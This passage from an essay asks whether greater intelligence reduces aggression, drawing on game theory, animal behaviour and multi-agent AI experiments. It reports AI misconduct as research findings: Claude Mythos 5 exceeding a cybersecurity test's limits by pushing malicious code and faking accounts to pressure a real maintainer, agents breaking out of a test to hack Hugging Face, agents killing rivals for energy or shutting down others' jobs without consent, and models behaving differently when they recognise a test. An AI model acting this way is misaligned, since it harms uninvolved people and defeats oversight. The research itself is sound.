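- **Peace at home isn't peace abroad.** A civilisation has to avoid destroying itself, but it can do that and still attack others. The Ngogo chimpanzees cooperated with each other while they killed their neighbours.
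- **A conqueror can survive too.** One power might end all wars on its planet by defeating everyone else, and then have no rivals left to fight at home.
- **Travellers may be unusual.** If all 5 warlike civilisations set out to visit other planets, but only 5 of the 100 peaceful ones do, then half of all visitors will be warlike.

Stephen Hawking warned in 2010 that an alien visit might go as badly for us as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. Bostrom thinks evolved aliens would probably have some familiar motives, such as avoiding injury, protecting their young and perhaps staying loyal to their own group. Those motives could make visitors either hostile or peaceful.

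Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, so every number in the example is a guess. Humanity has had nuclear weapons since 1945 without destroying itself, but that is a single case, and nobody would be here to discuss it if the outcome had been different.

### Bargaining between unequal minds

Columbus's arrival was disastrous for Native Americans partly because Europeans had better weapons. A difference in power can settle a dispute without fighting, as the political scientist James Fearon's model of war shows. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asks why states go to war when both would lose less by agreeing on the likely result in advance.

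Suppose two sides dispute something worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. The stronger side would win with probability 0.9, and each side would lose 0.05 in the fighting, whoever wins.

- The stronger side expects 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 from fighting, so it will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 0.85.
- The weaker side expects 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, so it will accept any settlement that leaves it at least 0.05.

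Every settlement that both sides will accept therefore gives the stronger side between 0.85 and 0.95. In general, if the stronger side wins with probability p and the costs are c₁ for it and c₂ for its rival, its share lies between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Because fighting is costly, there is always some settlement that both would prefer to a fight. Here is how the weaker side's share changes as the gap grows, with both costs still at 0.05:

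| Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's share | Weaker side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal sides) | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.94 to 1 | 0 to 0.06 |

No fight occurs in any row, even the last, where the weaker side may get nothing. When the stronger side's chance of winning is above 95%, the weaker side expects to lose more by fighting than it could gain, so it would give up everything to avoid a fight.

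The weaker side's best option is to make fighting more harmful to its rival. If it could raise that harm from 0.05 to 0.3, the stronger side would accept as little as 0.6, even with the same 90% chance of winning. Kant's devils likewise behave well because they can hurt one another.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational sides may fight anyway. One is that they know different things and have an incentive to bluff. Suppose the weaker side has a secret weapon and knows its real chance of winning is 30%. It will demand at least 0.25, but its rival still expects to win 90% of the time and will demand at least 0.85. They can't agree because those demands add up to 1.1. The weaker side could announce its weapon, but a side with no weapon would say the same thing, and revealing the details might make the weapon useless.

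Fearon thinks something like this happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but couldn't share its plans without making them less effective. Greater cognitive capacity would help each side estimate its chances, but also help it bluff.

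The other reason is that the sides may be unable to make binding promises, which is especially dangerous when one side is becoming more powerful. Suppose two equal sides share an income of 1 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war would keep all the income from then on. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.05 = 4.95 to each side. Sharing equally is worth 5, so both prefer peace.

Now suppose both know that after one year, one side's chance of winning will rise to 90%. Fighting then would be worth only 0.1 × 9 − 0.05 = 0.85 to the other side, so it would have to accept about 0.85 for the remaining nine years. Even if it received all of the first year's income, its total would be 1.85. It would do much better by attacking now. The rising side would promise to keep sharing equally, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger.

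Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. So if a sudden increase in cognitive capacity made one side much more powerful, it could cause a war even if both sides wanted peace. A large gap in power that has stopped growing would be less likely to cause a war, though worse for the weaker side.

Repeated dealings don't always make cooperation worthwhile. They did in the Warwick experiments because a cheated player could retaliate in the next round. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation can't protect either of them, because the victim would be dead.

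### How people treat other animals

People and farm animals are a real example of a very large gap in power. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among us but were too weak to resist us or make us fear their anger. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity but would owe them no justice, and he said that we stand in the same relation to animals. *Hume on Resentment* explains that, for Hume, a true society can exist only between rough equals.

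People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. Biologists usually class killing for food as predation rather than aggression, and very little of it resembles a fight. A chicken would have almost no chance of winning one, and what it keeps is roughly in line with the last row of the table.

The world produces about five times as much meat as it did in 1961, although scientists have since learned a great deal about what animals can feel. Usefulness gives animals only limited protection. Joshua Fox, who co-wrote *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, used horses as an example in a talk that Lincoln Cannon discusses. People had good reason to look after horses while they needed them for transport, but much less once they had cars.

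Cannon replies that the animal rights movement is gaining influence, and some evidence supports this too. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens in 2012. In 2022, after a report by Birch and colleagues on signs of sentience, Britain included crabs and octopuses in a law that requires ministers to consider animals' welfare. Fearon's model can't explain why people protect hens and crabs, which can't bargain or retaliate, but either Singer's argument or sympathy can. However, protecting animals often requires little sacrifice. The British government said that including crabs would not directly affect fishing or restaurants.

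More intelligent people may be slightly kinder to animals. Catharine Gale and colleagues reported in 2007 that, among 8,170 British adults, those who were vegetarian at 30 had scored about five points higher on intelligence tests at age 10. But only 4.5% called themselves vegetarian, a third of those still ate fish or chicken, and some may have chosen the diet for their own health.

Skill at moral reasoning seems to affect people's opinions about eating meat more than whether they eat it. In a survey that Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published in 2014, 60% of ethics professors said it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

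Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer later tested whether moral argument changes behaviour. They assigned university students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity, then checked receipts from campus restaurants. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed eating meat, and stayed at 52% among the others. This is good evidence that moral argument can change what some people do, at least for a while. But Hume could accept it too, because most of the students presumably disliked cruelty already, and the class may only have shown them how eating meat was connected to it.

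## Experiments with artificial agents

Researchers can test whether greater capacity reduces aggression by training a small neural network and a larger one in the same game and comparing what they learn. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. A similar experiment isn't possible in people, because researchers can't enlarge a person's brain.

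### Two games in which larger networks learned opposite habits

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind at the AI company DeepMind, reported in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They wrote two simple video games for pairs of players. Each player was a neural network that learned by trial and error which actions earned points.

In Gathering, players collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a while. They can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Removing a rival this way counts as aggression as defined here for artificial agents, because it disables another agent.

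In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf close enough to the capture gets a reward, and the reward is higher if both are there. A wolf can hunt alone or find its partner first and hunt with it. Hunting alone doesn't injure the other wolf, so this game measures cooperation rather than aggression.

Larger networks fired more often in Gathering but hunted alone less often in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by suggesting that larger networks are better able to learn difficult strategies. In Gathering, aggression is harder to learn because the player has to aim at a moving target, while a peaceful player can walk to the apples and almost ignore its rival. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because the player has to keep track of a partner as well as the prey.

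If network size is a reasonable proxy for cognitive capacity, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, then greater capacity helps an agent do things that are rewarded but difficult, and has no fixed effect on aggression. However, the comparison covered only two network sizes, and both networks were tiny by today's standards. Giving players in Gathering a beam that aims itself would be one way to test the explanation. If it is right, small networks should then fight about as much as large ones.

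Players also fired more when apples grew back slowly. When apples grew back faster than one player could collect them, even players that gave a lot of weight to future rewards didn't learn to fire.

Giving more weight to the future made Leibo's networks more aggressive in Gathering and less cooperative in Wolfpack. By default, each network discounted rewards by 1% per step of delay, so an apple 20 steps away counted for 82% of one available immediately. At 10% per step, the same apple would have counted for only 12%. Removing a rival takes time and brings rewards only later, so those rewards count for more when a network discounts the future less. Foresight had the opposite effect in the Warwick experiments. Students who thought ahead could see that a cheated partner would retaliate, but Leibo's networks didn't reason about how a rival would learn to respond.

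### Reasoning models that let others pay

Unlike these networks, language models have learned from a huge amount of human writing before they play. Some, known as reasoning models, are also trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. If everyone contributed everything, each agent would end up with 32 tokens instead of 20. But when all seven shared a pot, each token an agent contributed returned only about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) to that agent. A selfish agent would therefore contribute nothing and still take a share of what the others put in. The prompt included the rules but gave the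 agents no goal.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
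| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every model without reasoning training. However, the three rows for o3-mini, which differ only in how much the model reasons, show that its average contribution rose with effort. Differences in training can't explain that rise, so it is evidence against the idea that reasoning makes models selfish. Free-riding didn't follow the same pattern, because at high effort some agents gave nearly everything and others almost nothing.

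The agents could also join a group whose members rewarded and punished each other from a separate allowance of 20 tokens. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, while each token spent on a punishment took away three. As o3-mini reasoned more, the ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 to 0.88.

Punishment lowered the agents' earnings. At medium reasoning effort, every agent joined the group, and their contributions alone would have left each with about 47 tokens a round, but they averaged about 42. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment must account for the difference. At high effort the average was 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. More reasoning made this model contribute more to the group and also harm other agents more.

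### Withholding help that costs nothing

A selfish agent has a reason to free-ride in a public goods game. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents without that reason. Ten copies of a model each held some of 100 pieces of information, and each task required four pieces. An agent could ask the others for pieces it lacked. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked for missing pieces, sent what was requested and handed in finished work completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

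A group might fall short of that because its agents wouldn't help or because they were bad at the job. To tell these apart, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, agents mainly had to answer them, so a low score suggested that they were withholding. When the system answered all the requests, agents only had to ask for the right pieces and hand in their work, so a low score suggested incompetence. Scores are percentages of what the simple program achieved:

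| Model | Normal play | Requests automated (willingness) | Answers automated (competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both did badly in normal play. Flash shared what it had but was poor at asking, while o3 was good at asking but didn't share. In their private reasoning, some agents described withholding as a deliberate strategy. Withholding gained them nothing, so it looks like competitive drive that no reward explains. A 10% bonus for each piece they shared made the withholding models much more helpful.

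The willingness test may not measure willingness alone, however. Automating requests shouldn't hurt a group of willing agents, but o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17%, even though it had answered about 95% of requests truthfully in normal play. The automatic system sent requests to every agent that held a missing piece, so o3-mini may have struggled with the number of messages as well as being unwilling to answer them.

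More capable models didn't reliably do better or worse. Yadav and colleagues measured capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation between a model's rating and its group's performance was only 0.16. With eight models, the correlation would need to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

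### When a longer memory prolongs a quarrel

Memory is part of cognitive capacity, and a hermit crab that remembers losing to a rival can avoid another fight. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a longer memory often had the opposite effect. The researchers tested seven models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Two or three copies of the same model played each game for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The researchers told the agents to aim for long-term rewards and varied how many past rounds they could see, from none to 80.

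Agents that could see no past rounds mostly defected. Most models cooperated much more when they could see two rounds, because they could respond to what the other player had just done. As the models saw more past rounds, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80. In the other 10 combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

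Liu and colleagues think that past defections prolong conflict. When one agent defects and the other retaliates, both moves stay in the record for dozens of rounds, where they look like evidence that neither player can be trusted. The researchers tested this by replacing the real record with an invented, cooperative one of the same length. Cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the record, not its length, had reduced cooperation.

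Cooperation often declined less when the models answered without reasoning first, which suggests that reasoning about old grievances made the decline worse. The kind of reasoning mattered, though. The researchers gave one model, Mistral-7B, extra training on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. When it could see 80 rounds, the trained model cooperated more in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. Nearly all of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. But it also cooperated in games where the options had different names, so it hadn't just learned to repeat one answer.

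Better memory could make agents either more or less aggressive, depending on what they have to remember. For example, a crab may back down because it remembers a defeat, while a player may retaliate because it remembers being cheated.

### Where stronger models cooperate more

In several comparisons, the stronger model cooperated more. The largest is in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models from seven developers. Anthropic's two cheaper models, both called Haiku, cooperated about 40% of the time, and its four more capable models about 70%. Google's models became more cooperative with each main generation, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, compared with 6% for the smaller GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of the three.

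One possible reason is that stronger models better represent the cooperative norms in their training text. Another is that weaker models defect by mistake. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite an earlier simulation, GovSim, in which smaller models used up a shared resource despite good intentions. In the information-sharing game, Gemini 2.5 Pro's groups did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, whose main problem was incompetence.

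de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found clearer evidence of such mistakes. They compared three older models without reasoning training (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). As well as a prisoner's dilemma, the models played a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. Even an entirely selfish player should always cooperate. The older models did so only about 60% of the time, and the newer ones did so every time. GPT-4o once explained that defecting was "likely safer" because both players had defected in the previous round. That might be a sensible worry in a prisoner's dilemma, but here it only lost points.

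In the prisoner's dilemma, the newer models cooperated only slightly more overall, between 52% and 57% of the time, compared with 43% to 57% for the older ones. But they were selective, cooperating 91% of the time with a scripted partner that rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, and 18% of the time with one designed to exploit them. The researchers also showed the models pictures of facial expressions after each round, and these had some influence on the older models but no overall effect on the newer ones.

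Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's models became more cooperative. We would not expect such large changes in opposite directions if capability had a consistent effect on cooperation. Across all 25 models, which company developed a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Companies' training choices probably affect cooperation more than the capability of the resulting model does.

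Cooperation in these games also doesn't imply a weak competitive drive. All 25 models scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness, although their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Models that cooperated readily in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less when bargaining over how to divide a sum. A company that used one of them to negotiate contracts would probably still get a tough negotiator.

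Behaviour in a known last round can help show why a model cooperates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round, then never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. But Gemini's behaviour depended on what the researchers told it about its partner and how the partner had played. When de Melo and colleagues paired Gemini 3 with a generous partner that had a good reputation, it always cooperated in the last round. These results therefore don't establish that Gemini has a fixed motive to cooperate for gain, or that Claude cooperates on principle.

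### Killing for energy in a simulated world

Most of these games let agents cheat each other but not attack. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a world where they could kill each other, based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents move around a grid looking for food. Each agent lost energy at every step and died if it ran out. It could share energy with a neighbour, or attack the neighbour, killing it and taking its energy. The prompt described the world and the possible actions but didn't tell agents to survive.

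When energy was plentiful, agents often reproduced, and some models shared a lot. The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used one unit per step, so both would die within 20 steps unless one took the other's energy or they received help.

GPT-4o attacked in 83% of these trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. One agent sent its victim an apology before attacking. GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

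GPT-4o attacked and GPT-4o-mini didn't, which fits Masumori and Ikegami's claim that aggression appeared only in larger models. But GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, though they are larger than the other peaceful models from the same developers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Pro. Differences between developers and versions fit these results at least as well as differences in size.

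A stronger drive to survive does not fully explain which models attacked. In another test, the researchers asked agents to cross deadly poison to fetch treasure. Gemini 2.5 Pro entered the poison every time, even though it had killed for energy in half of its trials. GPT-4.1-mini never killed another agent but entered the poison only a third of the time.

When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the game description and one of six with it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

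### An attack on real people

In July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test in ways that affected real people or organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had given it the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, the usual safeguards against using it for hacking were off, and it exceeded the test's limits in this way in 9 of 43 runs.

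In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that nobody was harmed. The maintainer wasn't a rival and hadn't provoked the model, so if this was aggression, it was proactive, a planned means of solving the puzzle.

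Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so it may have been mistaken about who they were. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the scene without access to the real internet. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

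When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered, after about four additions, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the exercise. But when they let it continue the task, it still attacked, and it did so in every run even with 16 additions.

A mistaken belief therefore can't be the whole explanation. Information about the victim wasn't enough to prevent harm, just as in Yoshida and Man's experiment, where agents that could see a partner's hunger let the partner starve unless that hunger affected their own goals. A direct order worked better. Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs when the researchers added a section telling it not to.

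Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would hurt someone. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many of the other runs, the models may never have considered whether an attack would hurt anyone while they worked.

The seventh model, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. It also wrote more often that it might be in a test of its behaviour, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. In Anthropic's own simulation of the incident, two other newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did harmful things much less often than Mythos 5. Whenever they did, they had first stated, correctly, that the situation was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used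 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognising the test made newer models behave better.

### Agents that work for different people

Agents can also harm each other while doing ordinary office work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where several users wanted something from the same limited resource. It compared a single agent that served everyone, the coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent.

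In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Each researcher's agent could start jobs for that researcher, but it could also shut down or shrink other people's jobs. The GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times, and Anthropic's more capable Claude Opus 5 never did it. Opus 5 also spread the results more evenly among researchers than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models did, so this is another case in which a developer's more capable model was less aggressive.

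Leaving other agents' jobs alone didn't make a team successful. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for an Opus 5 coordinator. Sonnet 5 teams achieved 12%, compared with 32% for a Sonnet 5 coordinator. Inaction seems to have been a large part of the problem. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action during the run, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. Runs in which agents interfered with each other's jobs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference, possibly because an agent was deciding which jobs should go first.

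Another set of scenarios was set in a fully booked clinic, where an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving another patient's routine appointment to a new time. When Opus 5's agents failed to get a patient seen by the deadline, they had often booked a later day instead of moving anyone, which was polite to the other patients but could endanger the urgent one. Clearer instructions, including a rule to book urgent patients the same day, raised the teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

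An agent that never competes with others will sometimes fail the person it works for. Companies that sell agents therefore have a commercial reason to make them more competitive, even if they also try to prevent attacks.

### Capability, training and instructions change together

A newer model usually differs from an older one in its training text, its size, the behaviour its developer rewarded and how well it reasons. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these influences. When they limited how much the newer models could reason, those models still did better than the older generation at the harmony game, which suggests that some of the improvement came from training rather than from thinking longer about each move.

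Changing one thing about a single model is more informative. Liu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B extra training that made it far more cooperative but left its general ability about the same on tests of maths, factual knowledge and coding. Similarly, breeders in Siberia made foxes tame without selecting them for intelligence. If a developer adds this kind of training to each more capable model, capability and cooperation will rise together even if neither affects the other.

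Prompts cause a different problem because they often supply the goal. Yadav and colleagues told their agents to maximise the group's revenue, Liu and colleagues told theirs to seek long-term rewards, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave theirs no goal. A capable model that competes fiercely after being told to win may only be better at following instructions, and it might also be better at helping its rival if told to do that. Experiments without a stated goal avoid this problem, but the model then has to infer what the researchers want, and one sentence about a game can change what it infers.

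Stronger models may also be better at recognising that they are in an experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. This could bias results in either direction. A model may be more likely to attack if it concludes that its victim is imaginary, as Mythos 5's reasoning suggests, or less likely if it concludes that its conduct is being graded.

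The second possibility could make stronger models appear less aggressive than they are. Suppose that two models attack in 40% of runs when they believe a situation is real, and never when they suspect a test. If the weaker model recognizes 10% of tests and the stronger one recognizes 80%, researchers will record attack rates of 36% and 8%, even though the two models are equally aggressive when they believe the situation is real.

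## What would justify applying animal evidence to artificial systems

A guppy presumably doesn't know that it is in an experiment, so animal evidence doesn't have the problem of test recognition. But inferring that a relation found in animals also holds in artificial systems requires some reason to think that the two are alike in the ways that matter.

### Rats, mice and people

Scientists who test poisons on animals face the same difficulty. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews a 2008 book on the problem by the philosopher Daniel Steel, whose main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer than others, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer, and nobody could ethically feed aflatoxins to volunteers. So researchers had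 to work out whether people are more like rats or more like mice.

The simplest approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that two species are alike unless there is evidence that they differ. Trott points out that this makes the inference easier for someone who knows little about either species, because they know of few differences between them. With aflatoxins, the conclusion would also have depended on which rodent the researchers happened to test first.

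Steel prefers to compare the steps by which a cause produces its effect, a method he calls comparative process tracing. Researchers first trace the steps in the animal, then check those where the two species are most likely to differ, preferably late ones that every earlier effect has to pass through. For example, mice, rats and people all begin to break down aflatoxins in a similar way, but only mice then detoxify them very efficiently. Later, a product of the poison binds to DNA and causes a particular kind of mutation, which researchers found both in rats and in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were a better model for people than mice were, without having to trace the whole process in a living person.

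### The extrapolator's circle

Steel's method avoids what he calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers need to know how aflatoxins work in people before they can say that rats are a good model, but if they already knew that, they wouldn't need to study rats. Comparing a few well-chosen steps of the mechanism takes less knowledge than tracing all of them.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that this works less well for effects that nobody has observed yet. Some people had already eaten aflatoxins and developed cancer, so the only question was what had caused it. Khosrowi contrasts this with a plan to distribute bed nets against malaria in a place that has never had them. The nets reduced malaria elsewhere, but they work only if people hang them over their beds, and some people fish with them instead. Statistics from the new place can't show how people there will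 use the nets. Researchers can still test whether the insecticide on the nets kills local mosquitoes, and ask residents how they would use a net.

Predictions about future AI systems are like the bed net example, except that asking the system is less reliable. Claude Mythos 5, for example, could say when asked that an attack would harm a real person and then carry out the attack.

Researchers can test directly whether more capable agents attack less in existing systems, because programs are easy to restart. Once they have measured this, evidence from guppies adds little. For systems that don't exist yet, today's software is probably a better guide than any animal. Animal evidence is therefore much more useful for suggesting which causal steps to check than for predicting the result.

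### Which links exist in software

Khosrowi distinguishes three ways a cause can work differently in a new population. A factor may be present in a different amount, it may have a different effect, or the link may be missing. Software probably differs from animals in all three ways. Losing a fight usually harms an artificial agent less than an animal. A longer memory can prolong an agent's quarrels, whereas it would help a hermit crab avoid them. Software may also feel no pain.

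The first difference alone can lead a software agent to attack where an animal with equally good judgement would retreat. Suppose an animal correctly judges that it has a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 4, and that losing would subtract 10. Attacking has an expected value of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 10 = −5.8, so the animal retreats. A software agent has the same chance and judges it just as accurately, but its operator can restore it from a copy, so losing subtracts only 1. Attacking now has an expected value of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, so the agent attacks.

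Judgement and foresight both restrain an agent when it expects to lose more than it would gain by attacking. The expected loss is therefore a good late step in the process to compare between animals and artificial agents. If attacking is safe for a software agent, evidence that clever animals avoid dangerous fights doesn't apply to it. Temperament and feeling can restrain an animal even when attacking is safe, so they need to be checked separately.

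| Link | In animals | In software agents | What a designer could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from injury | A wound can kill | Often small, because operators keep copies | Fine the agent's owner, or keep no copies |
| Lasting identity | One body, which rivals can often recognise | Often missing | Give each agent a permanent name and a public record |
| Repeated meetings | Common among neighbours | Depends on the job | Pair the same agents again and let them remember |
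| Inherited temperament | Genes | Training has a similar role | Retrain the model |
| Feeling | Likely in many species | Unknown | Nobody knows how to add it, but designers can link one agent's goals to another's welfare |

Identity is less fixed in software than it looks. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry quotes Eric Drexler's description of systems of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and have no lasting identity as a group. Nobody can retaliate against an agent they cannot recognise.

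Recognition doesn't have to be reliable, though. In the prisoner's dilemma that the Warwick students played, with a 50% chance of another round, a player who defected gained 2 points at once, but lost an expected 23 later if the partner retaliated permanently. Defecting would therefore bring no net gain as long as the partner recognised the defector at least 2/23, or about 9%, of the time. Even a crude system of names might restrain agents in that game, although a game with a larger gain from defecting would require a more reliable one.

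On temperament, *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) compares what a language model has learned before an experiment to the evolutionary history in an animal's DNA. Its agents received no instructions about how to behave. When they had to compete to survive, attacks made up 9% to 14% of their actions even at moderate pressure. When every agent survived and they competed only to reproduce, they never attacked. Zador and LeCun note in *Scientific American* that male elephants, by contrast, often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. A prediction of the agents' behaviour based on elephants would therefore have been wrong.

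Feeling is the hardest link to check. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models can't suffer because they have no vulnerable body to maintain. Whether or not he is right, researchers can't yet vary how much a program feels, although they can vary the other links.

### Where competitive drive comes from

Zador and LeCun think machines lack an inherited drive to dominate because they never evolved one. They see intelligence as a tool, like horns, and the wish to use it against rivals as a product of natural selection. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight. Both sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so something else must explain the difference, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone.

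Their argument counts against the hope that clever machines will be peaceful as much as against the fear that they will take over. If growing horns doesn't create an urge to fight, it doesn't remove one either, so a machine that got a competitive drive from some other source could keep it as it became cleverer.

Reward is one such source. The networks in Leibo's Gathering game had no evolved ancestors and were not trained on text, but they learned to shoot their rivals because it got them more apples. Rewards for winning can have side effects. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Batu El and James Zou, who found that language models trained to compete for an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully. It also cites an experiment in which agents that rewrote their own instructions learned to win contracts by lying about their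 abilities.

Imitation is another. Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models because they absorb human values from their training text. But people also write about feuds, price wars and revenge, and a model can imitate those. The agents that attacked without instructions may have been imitating such behavior.

Boudry distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which persist from one situation to the next, from the goals of programs, which are narrow and depend on the task. He writes that an AI system will just sit there if nobody has asked it to do anything. One of his readers replied that agents now pursue goals over increasingly long periods. Another pointed to an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and concluded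 that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. This fits Boudry's view that such systems have no lust for power, but it also suggests that a narrow goal can be enough to cause an attack.

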